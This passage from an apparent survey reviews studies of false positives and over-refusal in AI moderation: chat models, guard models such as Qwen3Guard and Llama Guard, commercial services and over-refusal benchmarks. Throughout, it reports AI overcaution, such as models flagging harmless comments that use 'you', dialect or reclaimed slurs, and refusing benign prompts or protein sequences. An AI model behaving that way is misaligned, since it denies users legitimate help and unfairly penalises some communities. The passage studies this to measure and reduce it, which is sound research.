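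Naming a specific harm in the question can make a chat model more likely to flag harmless content. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) showed six chat models eight real conversations, none of which involved grooming, and collected 3,840 answers, half of them verdicts and half advice. One version of the question asked whether a participant was at risk, and another asked whether the participant was at risk of online grooming. They scored each verdict from +2, for a well-argued finding of no grooming, to −2, for a definite finding of grooming with harmful reasoning. On an innocuous chat between two minors, Claude 3 Opus averaged +1 on the general question and −1 on the one that named grooming. ChatGPT 4 stayed at +1 or above on both.

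The models also inferred wrongdoing from weak evidence. LLaMA 2 and Mistral took a boy's interest in "stuff" to mean drugs, even when the question didn't mention grooming. Because the scores combine the verdict with the quality of the reasoning, they can't be converted into an FPR. The test also included no real grooming, so it can't show whether the more cautious models would have caught more of it.

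### The word "you"

An error rate averaged over thousands of texts can hide a simple cue that causes many of the false positives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such a cue in 1.25 million comments from news sites. Usually four crowd workers had rated each comment, and Yue and Vance counted it as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments are toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of all the comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of the 5% sample it labelled.

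On that sample, Haiku flagged 19% of the non-toxic comments and missed 35% of the toxic ones. It flagged about three times as many comments as the crowd did. Because toxic comments are rare, nearly four in five of its flags were on comments that the crowd considered non-toxic.

Those false positives are concentrated in comments that address someone. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contain no "you", "your" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. When Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others, that rater's FPR rose only from 6% to 10%. Comment length doesn't explain Haiku's rise, because the same rise appears among comments of similar length. Haiku's FPR also rises, from 8% to 43%, among comments that no rater marked as toxic or insulting in any way.

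Comments that address someone might still differ from others in other ways, such as asking more questions or disagreeing more. To test the effect of the pronoun alone, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their" and so on, and had the models label each edited comment in the same batch as the original. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, the edit lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28% to 20% and Sonnet's from 34% to 22%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised Haiku's rate from 10% to 15%. Only the pronouns changed, so they must have caused these differences.

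Second-person pronouns cause only part of Haiku's false positives. Rewriting the sample's comments to remove second-person words lowered Haiku's overall FPR from 18.8% to 15.8% and its recall from 65.0% to 60.7%. Its d' was about 1.27 both before and after the edits, so Haiku flagged less but was no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. No one rated the edited comments, and an insult may be milder when it is about "them", so some of the drop in recall could come from comments that were no longer toxic.

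Raising a model's threshold until it flags as many comments as the crowd does removes many false positives, but not the bias against comments that address someone. If a "you" adds ten points to a comment's score, it still does so after the threshold goes up, so these comments remain more likely to cross it. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only the highest-rated ones, to match the crowd's total. Non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words were then 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none, compared with 4.1 times at Haiku's default threshold. For all seven language models in the study, the ratio at the crowd's flag rate was between 3.3 and 5.1.

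This kind of error can mislead researchers who use the labels. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show a slight fall. Rewriting the pronouns removed two thirds of Haiku's error in this trend. The error grew when Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, and grew much more when they let it reason at length before answering.

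Haiku has the same bias on Reddit, Wikipedia's discussion pages and the social network Gab. When asked about the same property that each forum's human labels measured, it flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it. The word made no difference to Haiku's false-positive rate in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party anyway.

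The news comments also show that one test reveals little about how readily a model flags content in general. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 15% of harmless items in Hu's test, but at its default threshold it flagged 57% of all the news comments, including more than half of those that the crowd considered non-toxic. The news comment test used different texts and a different question, which offered four answers from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

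### Groups, dialects and reclaimed slurs

Chat models also produce false positives on texts that mention particular groups. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three early chat models could detect hate speech that contains no openly hateful words. On two of three datasets, Llama-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b had much higher recall than precision, while GPT-3.5 had slightly higher precision than recall. Recall divided by precision equals the number of texts flagged divided by the number that are hateful, so Llama and Mixtral flagged more texts than were hateful. The gap between recall and precision varied with the wording of the question, ranging from 20 to 50 points across five prompt formats for Mixtral on one dataset.

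Zhang and colleagues attribute the false positives to harmless texts that mention a group alongside a sensitive topic, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". They note that the models did much better on ToxiGen, whose harmless statements tend to lack that combination. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, and no one tested the explanation by rewriting the headlines, as Yue and Vance did with pronouns. Hu's results also fit the explanation poorly, since Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless ToxiGen statements.

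A low false-positive rate on statements about groups doesn't necessarily mean that a model classifies them well. OLMo flagged only 1% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, but it missed 72% of the harmful ones. One it missed was "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or profanity.

For dialect, most of the evidence comes from older classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after researchers told them its probable dialect, so the models had learned part of the bias from people. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, later tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and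 found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. At any fixed threshold, a difference like that will usually produce more flags for African American English, though an average score doesn't measure the FPR directly.

*SLAyiNG* (2025) reports false-positive rates for two classifiers on a collection of harmless examples of queer slang. HateBERT labelled 31% of the examples toxic, and Dolma labelled 8% toxic. Both gave their highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. Dolma rated gay men's slang as the most toxic, while HateBERT rated bisexual women's slang as the most toxic. Replacing one classifier with the other would therefore change both the number of false positives and which communities they affect most.

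Chat models may well have similar biases, but Hu's error rates aren't broken down by dialect or group. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a way bias could enter during RLHF. Reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American Language than to matching texts in White Mainstream English. They also agreed with human preferences slightly less often on the African American Language texts. The experiment measured preferences between texts, so it doesn't show that chat models trained with these reward models flag the dialect more often.

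Crowd labels could also hide such a bias. If raters wrongly call a harmless tweet offensive because of its dialect, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The measured false positive rate for that dialect would then be too low, and a fairer model would appear to miss offensive tweets.

### Differences between harms

A model can over-flag one kind of harm and under-flag another. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) gave several models a written policy with each text and asked whether the text broke the policy. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with the ratio of flagged to harmful items calculated from precision and recall.

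| Harm | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: flags per harmful item | Llama: precision | Llama: recall | Llama: flags per harmful item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100% | 17% | 0.2 | 35% | 87% | 2.5 |
| Sexual content | 95% | 72% | 0.8 | 48% | 95% | 2.0 |
| Hate speech | 97% | 78% | 0.8 | 59% | 96% | 1.6 |
| Self-harm | 84% | 93% | 1.1 | 56% | 96% | 1.7 |
| Toxicity | 64% | 89% | 1.4 | 33% | 96% | 2.9 |

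GPT-4o flags too few texts for harassment, sexual content and hate speech. Toxicity is the only category for which it clearly flags too many. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity as incivility towards other people in the conversation, so many of these texts probably address someone directly. The bias that Yue and Vance found may partly explain these false positives, although they did not test GPT-4o.

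In this test, Llama flags too much in every category. The texts and format differ from Hu's, so its over-flagging is unlikely to come only from a tendency to answer (A).

Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained a model, CoPE, by fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The training data paired the same text with several policies, some of which forbade it and some of which allowed it. The model therefore couldn't rely on a general sense of what looks harmful and had to learn to apply the policy it was given. On unseen texts and policies, it reached 89% precision and 93% recall for hate speech, 93% and 87% for toxicity, but only 69% and 78% for harassment.

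These results suggest that, at least for hate speech and toxicity, most of Llama's false positives were avoidable, since a model of similar size had far fewer with only slightly lower recall. Some of CoPE's advantage may come from the labels. The researchers produced the training labels with an automated tool based on GPT-4 and hand-checked the cases where two wordings of a policy gave different answers. A model trained on such labels can learn the tool's habits as well as the policies.

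### Refusal to label

A chat model can also decline to give a verdict. Hu's format gave little opportunity to decline, and only 2 of 8,388 answers were unusable. In the grooming study, ChatGPT refused to assess two conversations in which minors discussed sex, so its scores exclude some of the hardest cases.

Refusals were far more common in *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which asked Claude models to screen protein sequences for biological hazards. The test had 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 399 of the stand-ins and 136 of the benign sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 368 and 24 respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it also allowed all 482 stand-ins.

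The error rates for Sonnet and Opus depend almost entirely on how one counts refusals. Ali and colleagues calculated the rates both excluding refusals and counting them as flags. The last row of the table, calculated from the same counts, gives the rates for a system that lets a sequence through unless the model explicitly flags it.

| Treatment of refusals | Sonnet 5: recall | Sonnet 5: FPR | Opus 4.8: recall | Opus 4.8: FPR |
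|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2% | 0% | 28% | 1.5% |
| Counted as flags | 83% | 38% | 83% | 8% |
| Counted as "allow" | 0.4% | 0% | 7% | 1.4% |

Excluding refusals gives the least useful figures, because the remaining sequences are an unusual selection. Sonnet gave a verdict on only 83 of the toxin stand-ins. Sonnet over-flags if refusals count as flags, and all of its false positives are refusals. If refusals count as permission instead, both models miss nearly everything they should flag.

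Opus's refusals correlated with hazard. It refused toxin stand-ins about 11 times as often as benign sequences, and treating its refusals as flags gives a d' of about 2.4. But Ali and colleagues warn that this correlation doesn't show that the model assessed the sequences. Their specialised classifier caught 99% of the toxin stand-ins at the same 8% FPR, so the sequences can be told apart more reliably than by Opus's refusals. Protein sequences are an unusual kind of text, and all three chat models came from Anthropic, so other models and subjects may produce far fewer refusals.

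### Safety training as a possible cause

None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training, because the models also differ in many other ways. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama are closer to a matched pair, but they differ in both their training and their way of answering.

Some of the errors also occur in classifiers without a chatbot's safety training. In Yue and Vance's study, Detoxify, a conventional toxicity classifier, flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 3.2 times as often as those with none. Qwen's ratio was similar, at 3.3, at the same overall flag rate. The classifiers that penalise dialect and reclaimed slurs are also conventional. Biased labels or misleading patterns in the training texts can evidently produce these false positives without any training in refusal.

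Refusals to label are a more plausible product of safety training, since a model taught to decline dangerous requests could also learn to decline to assess dangerous material. But a developer can also block requests with a separate filter, and a count of refusals doesn't distinguish these blocks from the model's own refusals. Comparing aligned models with "uncensored" versions comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training.

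## Guard models and moderation services

Developers train guard models specifically to tell harmful text from harmless text, training that the chat models in Hu's test did not have. Many guard models miss harmful text more often than they flag harmless text.

### How a guard is built

Developers start with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content that count as harmful. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, describes the process in unusual detail in its technical report on the guard model Qwen3Guard. Its taxonomy has eight categories, from violence to copyright violation, plus a ninth, used only for prompts, that covers attempts to override an assistant's instructions.

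The next step is to collect labelled examples. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million prompts and responses. The team wrote starting prompts for each category and had language models generate more, sometimes telling them to include words such as "bomb" or "TNT". To keep the guard from learning irrelevant cues, it also made pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". That pair teaches the guard that "make" is not a sign of harm, but the guard would need a harmless question about bombs to learn the same about "bomb".

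Harmful responses are harder to collect because safety-trained models rarely write them, so the team generated them with base models. Several Qwen chat models then voted on the labels. The winning labels had an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set. As with CoPE, the guard may have learned the biases of the models that labelled its data, including any tendency to over-flag.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a guard model to output the correct label for a text, given the taxonomy. The guard's score is the probability of the harmful label. Hu calculated it as for the chat models, but with each guard's own labels ("safe" and "unsafe", or "no" and "yes") instead of the letters (A) and (B).

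The mix of examples affects where the line falls. In Qwen's early experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an even mix, made the guard more permissive on borderline texts. Elkan's formula for unbalanced training data predicts the same. (Qwen's description of a later training step gives the opposite direction and doesn't explain the difference.)

### Guards and chat models on the same items

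Hu ran four guards on six of the seven test sets, leaving out the set describing right and wrong conduct because content guards aren't meant to judge morals. In the table, d' and c come from Hu's average error rates, and Gemma-2-9B's figures are for the same six sets.

| Model | FPR | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.1 | +0.6 |
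| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B (chat model) | 28% | 8% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Mean of six chat models | 32.9% | 18.2% | – | – |

All four guards have a false positive rate (FPR) well below the chat models' mean of 33%. That mean drops to about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, and one chat model, OLMo-2-7B, has a lower FPR (11%) than WildGuard or Aegis. Still, none of the guards over-flags much. WildGuard and Aegis have similar rates of false positives and false negatives, but each was trained on data that overlaps one of the test sets, so both would probably do worse on unfamiliar text.

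ShieldGemma's low FPR comes from a high threshold rather than from a better ability to distinguish harmful from harmless items. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, so comparing it with Gemma-2-9B gives a rough idea of what guard training changed. ShieldGemma flags far fewer harmless items than the chat model, but its d' is slightly lower. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14 types. The two models also received different instructions, so training may not explain the whole difference.

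A guard that misses more harmful messages but makes fewer false flags may still be the right one to use. On the stream of 100,000 messages with 1% harmful, Llama Guard 3 would make about 4,750 false flags and miss 345 harmful messages, while WildGuard would make about 12,970 false flags and miss 109. WildGuard therefore makes about 35 extra false flags for each extra harmful message it catches. Llama Guard 3 is the better choice for an operator who thinks a miss is less than about 35 times as bad as a false flag.

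### A ranking by recall

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts, 55% of which were labelled unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe texts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%.

They use recall as the main measure and argue that missing a harmful text is riskier than flagging a harmless one. Like the earlier descriptions of the two errors, theirs ranks one as worse without stating how much worse. A program that flagged everything would rank first on recall, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

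The paper doesn't report FPRs, but its precision and recall figures imply them. The table shows seven of the guards.

| Guard | Rank by recall | Miss rate | FPR, all safe texts | FPR, least toxic texts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1 | 16% | 46% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 2 | 23% | 31% | 9% | 1.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 3 | 26% | 33% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 5 | 31% | 25% | 8% | 1.2 |
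| ShieldGemma 2B | 11 | 55% | 12% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12 | 67% | 11% | 7% | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13 | 75% | 7% | 3% | 0.8 |

(The paper's confusion matrices imply higher FPRs for the guards with low recall, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4. Its tables agree with one another, so the figures here follow the tables.)

The ranking mostly reflects each guard's threshold. Qwen3Guard came first and ShieldGemma eleventh, yet they have the same d'. If 1% of texts were harmful, Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag about 218 more harmless texts than second-placed Nemotron for each extra harmful text it caught. Five of the 14 guards have a false positive rate above their miss rate, and the other nine have a higher miss rate.

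These FPRs are weak evidence about ordinary text, however. All 35,938 safe texts come from one of the four sources, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if the highest of its seven scores was above 0.5, and safe otherwise. About 79% of the safe texts have a highest score between 0.3 and 0.5, so Perspective rated most of them at least somewhat toxic.

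The test therefore mainly measures how often a guard disagrees with another classifier about borderline text. Most of the guards' FPRs are less than half as high in the column for the least toxic texts, the 7,479 with no score above 0.3. Qwen3Guard still flagged a quarter of these texts, which suggests over-flagging, at least by Perspective's standard.

The labels may also make every guard look worse than it is. Each text in RealToxicityPrompts has an opening and a continuation, and Harsh and colleagues averaged their scores, although they say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards were given only the openings, part of each label depended on text that wasn't in their input. That could help explain why the d' values are much lower than in Hu's comparison.

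### Errors by topic

Llama Guard 4 missed two thirds of the unsafe texts in that evaluation, but it can also over-flag. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether content filters could spot training data that makes models misbehave. As a control, they ran Llama Guard 4 on samples of 400 answers containing good or bad advice.

| Advice | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by a GPT-4o judge |
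|---|---|---|
| Good medical | 18.3% | 0% |
| Bad medical | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Prudent financial | 48.8% | 0% |
| Risky financial | 97.3% | 99.0% |

The guard flagged bad advice much more often than good, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that on advice it detects the domain rather than the harm. Its d' is about 1.6 for the medical answers and 2.0 for the financial ones, similar to that of the guards in Hu's test. The topic probably raises the scores of good and bad advice alike, so a threshold that works for other subjects is too low for finance.

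The false positives have been traced to the guard's category for specialised advice. If that category forbids all financial and medical advice, the guard is applying its policy correctly and the fault lies in the taxonomy. An operator whose assistant is supposed to discuss pensions should remove the category, if possible, rather than raise the threshold for every topic, which would let through more harm of other kinds.

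### Cues that stand in for harm

Some detectors read a chat model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, instead of producing a written label. A small classifier called a probe sorts these activations into malicious and benign. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections they had trained on. But a much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%, which suggested that the probes might also be relying on wording.

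To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the collections, the probes flagged 17% or less. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of malicious prompts in the training data. They had also learned individual words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include the question about killing a Python process.

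The same reliance on wording made the probes miss harmful prompts. On two new collections of such prompts, they caught 43% at best and in some cases almost none. The benign training prompts were everyday instructions, which differ from the malicious ones in many ways besides being harmless, so a probe could do well in training without learning anything about harm. Guard models are far larger and train on more varied data, so these error rates don't apply to them, but they can learn shortcuts in the same way.

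One such shortcut is to treat the language of refusal as a sign that a response is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled unharmful. The labels may well be right, but a guard can learn the shortcut from them and then miss harmful content that appears alongside a refusal.

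The imbalance arises because developers usually collect safe responses from safety-trained models, which mostly refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training. A later dataset, Aegis2, added 5,200 safe responses that also explain the danger, offer other help or change the subject. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on Aegis2 were much less prone to the shortcut. The comparison isn't controlled, because those guards differ from WildGuard in other ways, but it fits the view that the training data causes these misses.

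### Designs that let the deployer set the line

A guard model with a fixed taxonomy applies its developer's definition of harm on every platform. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes a model that instead reasons about whether a text breaks a policy written by the deployer before labeling it. The policy can include exceptions, so a medical service could forbid dangerous dosing instructions while allowing ordinary advice.

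OpenAI tested the model by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The 120-billion-parameter version was correct on 46.3% of texts and the 20-billion-parameter version on 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. Like accuracy, the score doesn't distinguish over-flagging from under-flagging.

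How well this design works depends heavily on the policy and on whether the test labels follow it. With policies that OpenAI had written or adapted, the 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.83 on OpenAI's own moderation test set and 0.80 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. Its F1 was 0.38 in the 14-guard evaluation, which used policies for each of that benchmark's harm categories. The labels based on Perspective's scores probably don't match those policies, but the model also missed 64% of the human-labelled harmful items from BeaverTails.

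OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. Internally, it therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its own reasoning model examines. The reasoning model can correct these classifiers' false positives but not their misses, because missed content is never passed to it.

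Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on the platform's rules. The deployer can choose strict mode, which treats these texts as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe. To find such texts, Qwen split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then classified the other half, and Qwen labelled the texts on which the two models disagreed "controversial".

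An operator can make Qwen3Guard over-flag or under-flag by changing its mode. Harsh and colleagues' results for the guard are for strict mode, where it has a 16% miss rate and an implied FPR of 46%. In loose mode, its miss rate is 53% and its FPR is about 7%, and it falls from first to tenth in their ranking.

Neither strict nor loose mode is better in general. For the 8-billion-parameter version, strict mode has an F1 of 91.4 on the prompts in Aegis, compared with 76.0 for loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode does better, with 81.3 to strict mode's 68.8. Qwen attributes this to differences in what the test sets count as harmful, and reports that WildGuard also fits Aegis well but is too restrictive for OpenAI's set. The test sets differ more on prompts than on responses. Qwen suggests that under some test sets' standards, borderline prompts should pass because the assistant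 can be relied on to answer safely, while under others a filter should stop them first. So part of what looks like over-flagging on a prompt test is a disagreement about whether the filter or the assistant should prevent harm.

Qwen's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses whichever mode scored better on each set. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing which will fit better. If either mode is used for all seven sets, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard model.

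### Seven moderation systems compared

Many platforms use a ready-made moderation service instead of running their own guard model. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, but they are probably using or considering systems like the commercial ones the school's researchers tested.

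In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They generated about 1.34 million sentences by combining the names of 125 social groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. When two sentences differ only in the group named, any difference in score must come from how the system treats that name.

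On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. These averages don't show which system flags more, because the systems use different scales and thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that Mistral's service flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, but Mistral's would not.

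False positives were less common. On positive sentences without slurs, five of the systems had average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. These averages and the services' thresholds imply that Mistral's service flagged at most about 16% of the sentences and OpenAI's at most 5%. Mistral's high scores were concentrated on certain groups. It scored positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored them 0.02 to 0.03. Some of these high scores may not be false positives, because whether praise for the Klan is harmless depends on the moderation policy.

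The systems disagreed just as sharply about slurs in positive sentences. When the slurs were against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude appears to score the slur as harmful in any context, while OpenAI's service appears to base its scores more on the sentiment of the whole sentence. Claude will therefore flag more reclaimed slurs, but OpenAI's service will miss more insults that come with a compliment.

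Fasching and Lelkes also found that the chat models' thresholds varied by group. Claude and GPT-4o labeled nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they had given it. The two moderation services each apply one threshold to all groups, but their scores differ by group, so they still treat groups unequally. All seven systems date from 2024 or earlier and the test sentences follow templates, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products or real posts.

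### Why guards miss harmful text

Harms that a guard's taxonomy leaves out count as misses when a test includes them, and they can outnumber the guard's other misses. If a guard catches 95% of the harms on its list, but half of the harmful items in a test fall outside the list, it will miss about 52% of the harmful items, which is close to ShieldGemma's miss rate in Hu's test.

A short list of categories also keeps the FPR down, since each category is another chance for a false flag. DuoGuard, one of the 14 guards, flags a text if any of its 12 category scores is above one half. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, all 12 would flag 11% of them, while four would flag 4%. Adding categories therefore tends to reduce misses but increase false positives, as Llama Guard 4's advice category seems to have done.

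The number of categories matters less than whether they match the harms in the test. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories but missed a larger share of the unsafe texts than ShieldGemma 2B, which has four. Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of the violent texts and 88% of the profane ones. This is more likely because its taxonomy, which comes from the industry group MLCommons, has no category for swearing than because it relies on keywords, as Harsh and colleagues suspect. They base their suspicion on its good results on violence and self-harm and its bad results on harassment, profanity and threats, which they call implicit harms. But profanity is the easiest harm to detect by keyword.

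Gaps in the training data can cause a guard to miss harmful prompts even within its stated scope. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall recall of the 14 guards, but it missed 45% of the 154 harmful prompts from one source, StrongREJECT. The guards with the next four highest recall scores caught all 154. These prompts involve violence, sexual content and hate, which Qwen3Guard's taxonomy covers, but its training data may have included too few prompts like them.

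Lowering the threshold can catch some of these missed texts, as the SEA-SafeguardBench results for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 suggest. But if a guard has never learned to recognise a kind of harm, it may score such texts no higher than ordinary messages, in which case no threshold will catch them without also flagging a large share of harmless messages.

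## Over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many an assistant refuses. Researchers have to infer from the assistant's reply whether it treated a request as harmful, because it doesn't return a label as a guard model does.

### Refusals as verdicts

Assistants refuse requests for reasons other than harm, so treating a refusal as a judgment that the request is harmful is only an approximation. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), Claude Opus 5 often declined to answer questions such as which British funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. Two AI coders read its refusals of 60 such questions. Both concluded that it had declined because it would be guessing in 53 cases, and they never both concluded that it found the request wrong. Jordan also cites research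 showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could register a request as harmless and still refuse it.

A model that doesn't refuse a request hasn't necessarily judged it harmless. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under a range of instructions, using XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They counted everything except an explicit refusal as a non-refusal, including clarifying questions and offers of safer help. Their average d' and c correspond to refusal rates of about 77% for unsafe requests and 5% for safe ones, which looks like a bias against flagging. But about a third of all replies across the whole study, which also covered conflicting instructions, were clarifying questions, so some of the apparent misses were probably cautious replies.

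Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues) and the later test in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) both include requests for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. XSTest counts it as full compliance if the assistant objects that the question has no sensible answer, while *Beyond Over-Refusal* counts it as a partial refusal if the assistant replies that it doesn't know.

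### How the tests are made

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some set violence in a video game, and others ask about historical atrocities or the definition of a crime. The researchers then made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Because both questions contain the word "kill", a model can't do well on both sets just by reacting to that word.

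They tested three models in 2023, two of them both with and without a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts).

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partially refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 2% |
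| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1% | 1% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games. In many of its partial refusals, it objected to a literal reading of the question and then answered the real one. For example, it called killing time at an airport unsafe, then suggested ways to do it. Mistral 7B scored nearly perfectly because it answered almost everything, including the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, and most of its false positives were questions about fictional characters' private details.

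OR-Bench (2024) uses language models to write seemingly toxic prompts. It has 80,000 prompts labelled benign, 600 labelled toxic, and a "hard set" of more than 1,000 supposedly benign prompts that at least three models had refused. Its scoring separates direct refusals from indirect ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adopts this scheme and counts both as refusals.

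The hard set is deliberately difficult, so it is likely to overstate how often a model refuses ordinary requests. *ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further in selecting for refusals, by repeatedly rewriting prompts and keeping those that models refused. Ten models refused an average of 64% of the resulting 1,855 prompts.

### Current models

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way. The table shows the refusal rates on three benign sets and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

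| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |

(These are refusals written by the models themselves. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 16.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts sent to Opus 5.)

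XSTest is now close to saturated, with scores so near the limit that they barely distinguish one model from another. The six models refused between one and seven of its 250 safe prompts, so two or three questionable labels could account for most of a model's refusals.

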